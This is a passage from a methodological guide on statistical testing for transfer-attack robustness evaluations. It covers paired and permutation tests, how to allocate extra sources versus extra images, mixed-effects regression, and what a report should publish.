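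*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for test questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Similarly, B's advantage under attack 1 could be clear for these six sources but uncertain for others.

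Even with fixed sources, the pooled test is not quite right, because the same 1,000 images appear with every source and an image that fools a target once is more likely to fool it again. The correct unit in this case is the image, so the analyst averages each image's outcomes over the six sources for each target, then runs a paired test on the 1,000 differences. If every source succeeded on exactly the same images, the pooled z of 4.9 would fall to 2.0. Pairing the two targets on each image would raise it somewhat, but the final value can't be calculated from the source-level rates alone.

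Treating the six source models as fixed makes sense if they are the only ones a realistic attacker could obtain. In most studies, though, the sources are the models the researchers happened to download, and readers will assume the result applies to other sources too. The random-source analysis fits that broader interpretation better, although it assumes the six are a fair sample of some population.

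*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured how much various mistakes in data handling inflate a classifier's scores. It averaged 15 results for each of eight datasets (five data splits for each of three models), then ran signed-rank tests on the eight averages and applied the Holm correction for multiple tests. It described the tests as evidence about its own collection of datasets, with no guarantee that the results hold for others.

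The population of sources also needs a description, because defended and undefended sources can rank the same targets differently. Splitting the example's six sources into three defended and three undefended would answer a clearer question, but each t-test would have only two degrees of freedom, and t would have to exceed 4.30 for significance.

### The weakness of t-tests on six values

de Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated t-tests on two to five values per group, with 100,000 repetitions of each case. When the data were normally distributed and there was no real effect, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%, even with two values. A small sample is therefore not a reason to reject the test outright.

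Skewed data are a bigger problem. A paired t-test is a one-sample t-test on the differences, and de Winter found that the one-sample test gave false positives 15.3% of the time with three values from a very skewed distribution, and still 13.9% of the time with 15. Differences between two ASRs are probably less skewed, but one unusual source could skew them, and six values are too few to check.

Small samples also miss real effects. With five values, de Winter's one-sample test detected a real effect 40% of the time when the true mean was one standard deviation above zero, and 91% of the time when it was two. A's observed gains are 4.6 and 2.5 standard deviations, while B's are 1.1 and 1.4, so a variant like B could easily fail the test even if its advantage were real. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) adds that small samples exaggerate the effects they do detect, so B's true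 gain under attack 2 may be less than 5 points.

Removing a single source can also change the conclusion. B's p-value under attack 1 rises from 0.045 to 0.095 without source 3 and falls to 0.022 without source 5.

An analyst who doubts the normality assumption might try a permutation test. If the variant and the baseline are equally robust, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore tries all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs for the six differences, and the p-value is the fraction whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. The smallest possible p-value is 2/64 = 0.031, which A reaches under both attacks and B reaches under attack 2. After correction, the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.19 with Holm and 0.06 with Benjamini-Hochberg, so none of the differences is significant, including A's 11-point gain.

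The t-test does better here only because it assumes a normal distribution. With a family of six tests, the permutation test needs at least eight sources before any result can be significant after Holm correction (2/2⁸ = 0.0078, just below 0.05/6 = 0.0083). The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same limit.

### More sources or more images

Suppose that the analyst can afford to expand the study. A simple model shows where the extra effort should go. Write the measured ASR of target v under attacks from source s as

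ASR(s→v) = μ_v + a_s + g_sv + e_sv,

where μ_v is the target's average ASR over the population of sources, a_s is the source's general strength, g_sv is the source-by-target variation (how far this source suits this target unusually well or badly), and e_sv is the error from using a limited number of images.

Subtracting the variant's ASR from the baseline's cancels a_s but leaves two g terms and two e terms. If g has standard deviation σ and each ASR is near p, the standard error of the mean difference over m sources and n images is

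SE = √{ [ 2σ² + 2p(1 − p)/n ] / m }.

If σ = 5 points and p = 30%, the first term is 2 × 25 = 50 squared points. With 1,000 images, the second term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7/1,000 = 0.00042, or 4.2 squared points. With six sources, the standard error is then √(54.2/6) = 3.0 points. Increasing the number of images to 10,000 cuts the second term to 0.42 squared points but the standard error only to 2.9 points. Even with unlimited images, the standard error would be √(50/6), which also rounds to 2.9 points. Using 24 sources with the original 1,000 images reduces it to √(54.2/24) = 1.5 points.

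The model assumes that the sources are a random sample from the population the claim is about, that they are independent of each other, and that σ is the same for every target. Four versions of one architecture would count as fewer than four independent sources. The model also assumes that image errors are independent between targets and between sources. Pairing usually makes the assumption of independence between targets slightly pessimistic. Independence between sources is more doubtful, because all the sources normally attack the same images.

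In the worst case, an image has the same effect on the comparison whichever source attacks it. Adding sources would then not reduce image error, and the formula would become √[2σ²/m + 2p(1 − p)/n]. The table gives the standard error in points under both assumptions.

| Sources | Images per source | Attacked images per target | SE, independent image errors | SE, fully shared image errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
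| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 250 | 6,000 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

With 1,000 images, quadrupling the number of sources reduces the standard error more than using ten times as many images, under either assumption. In the last row, spreading the original 6,000 trials over 24 sources nearly halves the standard error if image errors are independent, but increases it if they are fully shared. Giving each source its own 250 images and testing them on every target avoids this problem and keeps the comparison paired.

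*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit in leaderboards for AI agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Scaffolds correspond to the sources in the example, and tasks to the images. The paper measured the reliability of model rankings as the share of variance in the scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the models. Across nine benchmarks, most with only two scaffolds, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited extra tasks would add at most 0.097. On the least reliable benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, they would raise reliability from 0.148 to 0.153.

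Rankings of fixed model-scaffold combinations were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. As with fixed and random sources, data that support a narrow claim well can be poor evidence for a broader one.

The σ of 5 points is also more pessimistic than the example, where B's differences under attack 1 imply a σ of about 2.2 points once image error is removed. If B's true gain is 4 points and its standard deviation stays at 3.7, about nine sources would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain in a single test. The Bonferroni cut-off for six tests would require about 14. These source counts are probably too low if B's observed gain is exaggerated.

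### Mixed-effects logistic regression

The t-test works on source averages. Mixed-effects logistic regression works on the individual outcomes, and it can treat both sources and images as samples. For one attack, a suitable model is

log[ P/(1 − P) ] = β_v + a_s + g_sv + w_i + h_iv,

where P is the probability that an attack built on source s fools target v on image i. The fixed effect β_v describes the target, and the difference between two targets' β values is the result of interest. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions. The terms a_s and w_i are random intercepts for the source's general strength and the image's general difficulty. The terms g_sv and h_iv let the difference between targets vary by source and by image, and statisticians often call these random slopes.

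Item difficulty can matter a lot, and an ordinary logistic regression ignores it. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how multimodal models respond to pressure from users, the random intercept for test items had a variance of 2.745. A logistic model's residual variance is always 3.29, so differences between items made up about 45% of the total variance.

A model with random intercepts but no random slopes can repeat the pooling error. It allows some sources to be stronger than others but assumes that the variant has the same advantage against every source on the log-odds scale. With the example's data, it would give B a standard error close to the pooled one. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by including random slopes for its experimental condition, so the effect could vary between questions.

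*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, shows how much the choice of statistical model can matter. The difference in correctness between the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046 in a test paired by paper, but below 0.001 in a mixed model. The study attributes the change to the mixed model's greater statistical power. Part of the change may instead come from the mixed model's structure, because its only random effect was an intercept for each paper, so the gap between reviewers could not vary from paper to paper.

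Regression is most useful when the matrix has gaps. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) planned 22,500 attacks on language models and obtained 20,812 usable results. Its mixed model included random intercepts for target model, risk area and instruction template. The paper tested each property of the instructions by comparing regression models with and without that property, then applied the Holm correction to the pairwise comparisons. Regression also works when each source has different images, and it can estimate the effect of a source's defence.

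The method must estimate the variance of g_sv from only six sources, and the usual z-tests treat that estimate as exact, which can make p-values too small. Hardy and colleagues used Bayesian versions of these models with cautious priors because sparse data can make variance estimates unstable. According to NIST's announcement, mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages but rely on more assumptions.

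The regression also gives its results as odds ratios. A fall in ASR from 30% to 26% is an odds ratio of 0.82, which most readers will find harder to interpret than a drop of 4 percentage points. The analyst can convert the results back to percentage points by averaging the predicted probabilities. For a complete matrix like the one in the example, the t-test is easier to check and makes a good main analysis, with the regression as a supplement.

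### What a report should publish

Krishnamachari lists ten minimum requirements for an experimental evaluation, including defining the unit of analysis, giving effect sizes with 95% intervals and showing where the method does not help. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a study of models that control robots, has a good format for reporting the tests. Its table lists the number of observations, both means, the test, the corrected p-value and two measures of effect size for comparisons in a family of 13. The table includes a 3.7-point gap between two models that was not significant after correction (p = 0.30).

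A report on transfer attacks should publish:

- the claim, including the attacks, the budget and the population of sources it covers;
- each source's architecture, training and defence, any relation to the targets, and the rule used to choose it;
- the definition of success and the inputs in the denominator, with the judge's error rates for each target if success needs a judge;
- the full matrix for each attack, with counts as well as percentages, and white-box results for every target;
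- the unit of replication and the number of units, including how many times the developers trained each variant, since one training run cannot support a claim about the recipe;
- the mean difference, standard deviation, interval, and unadjusted and adjusted p-values for every planned comparison, whether or not it was significant;
- the family of tests, the correction and the date on which the analyst fixed them, with a label on any test added later;
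- the outcome of every individual attack.

For the constructed example, the last item is a file with 1,000 rows, one per image, and 48 columns, one per combination of four targets, six sources and two attacks.
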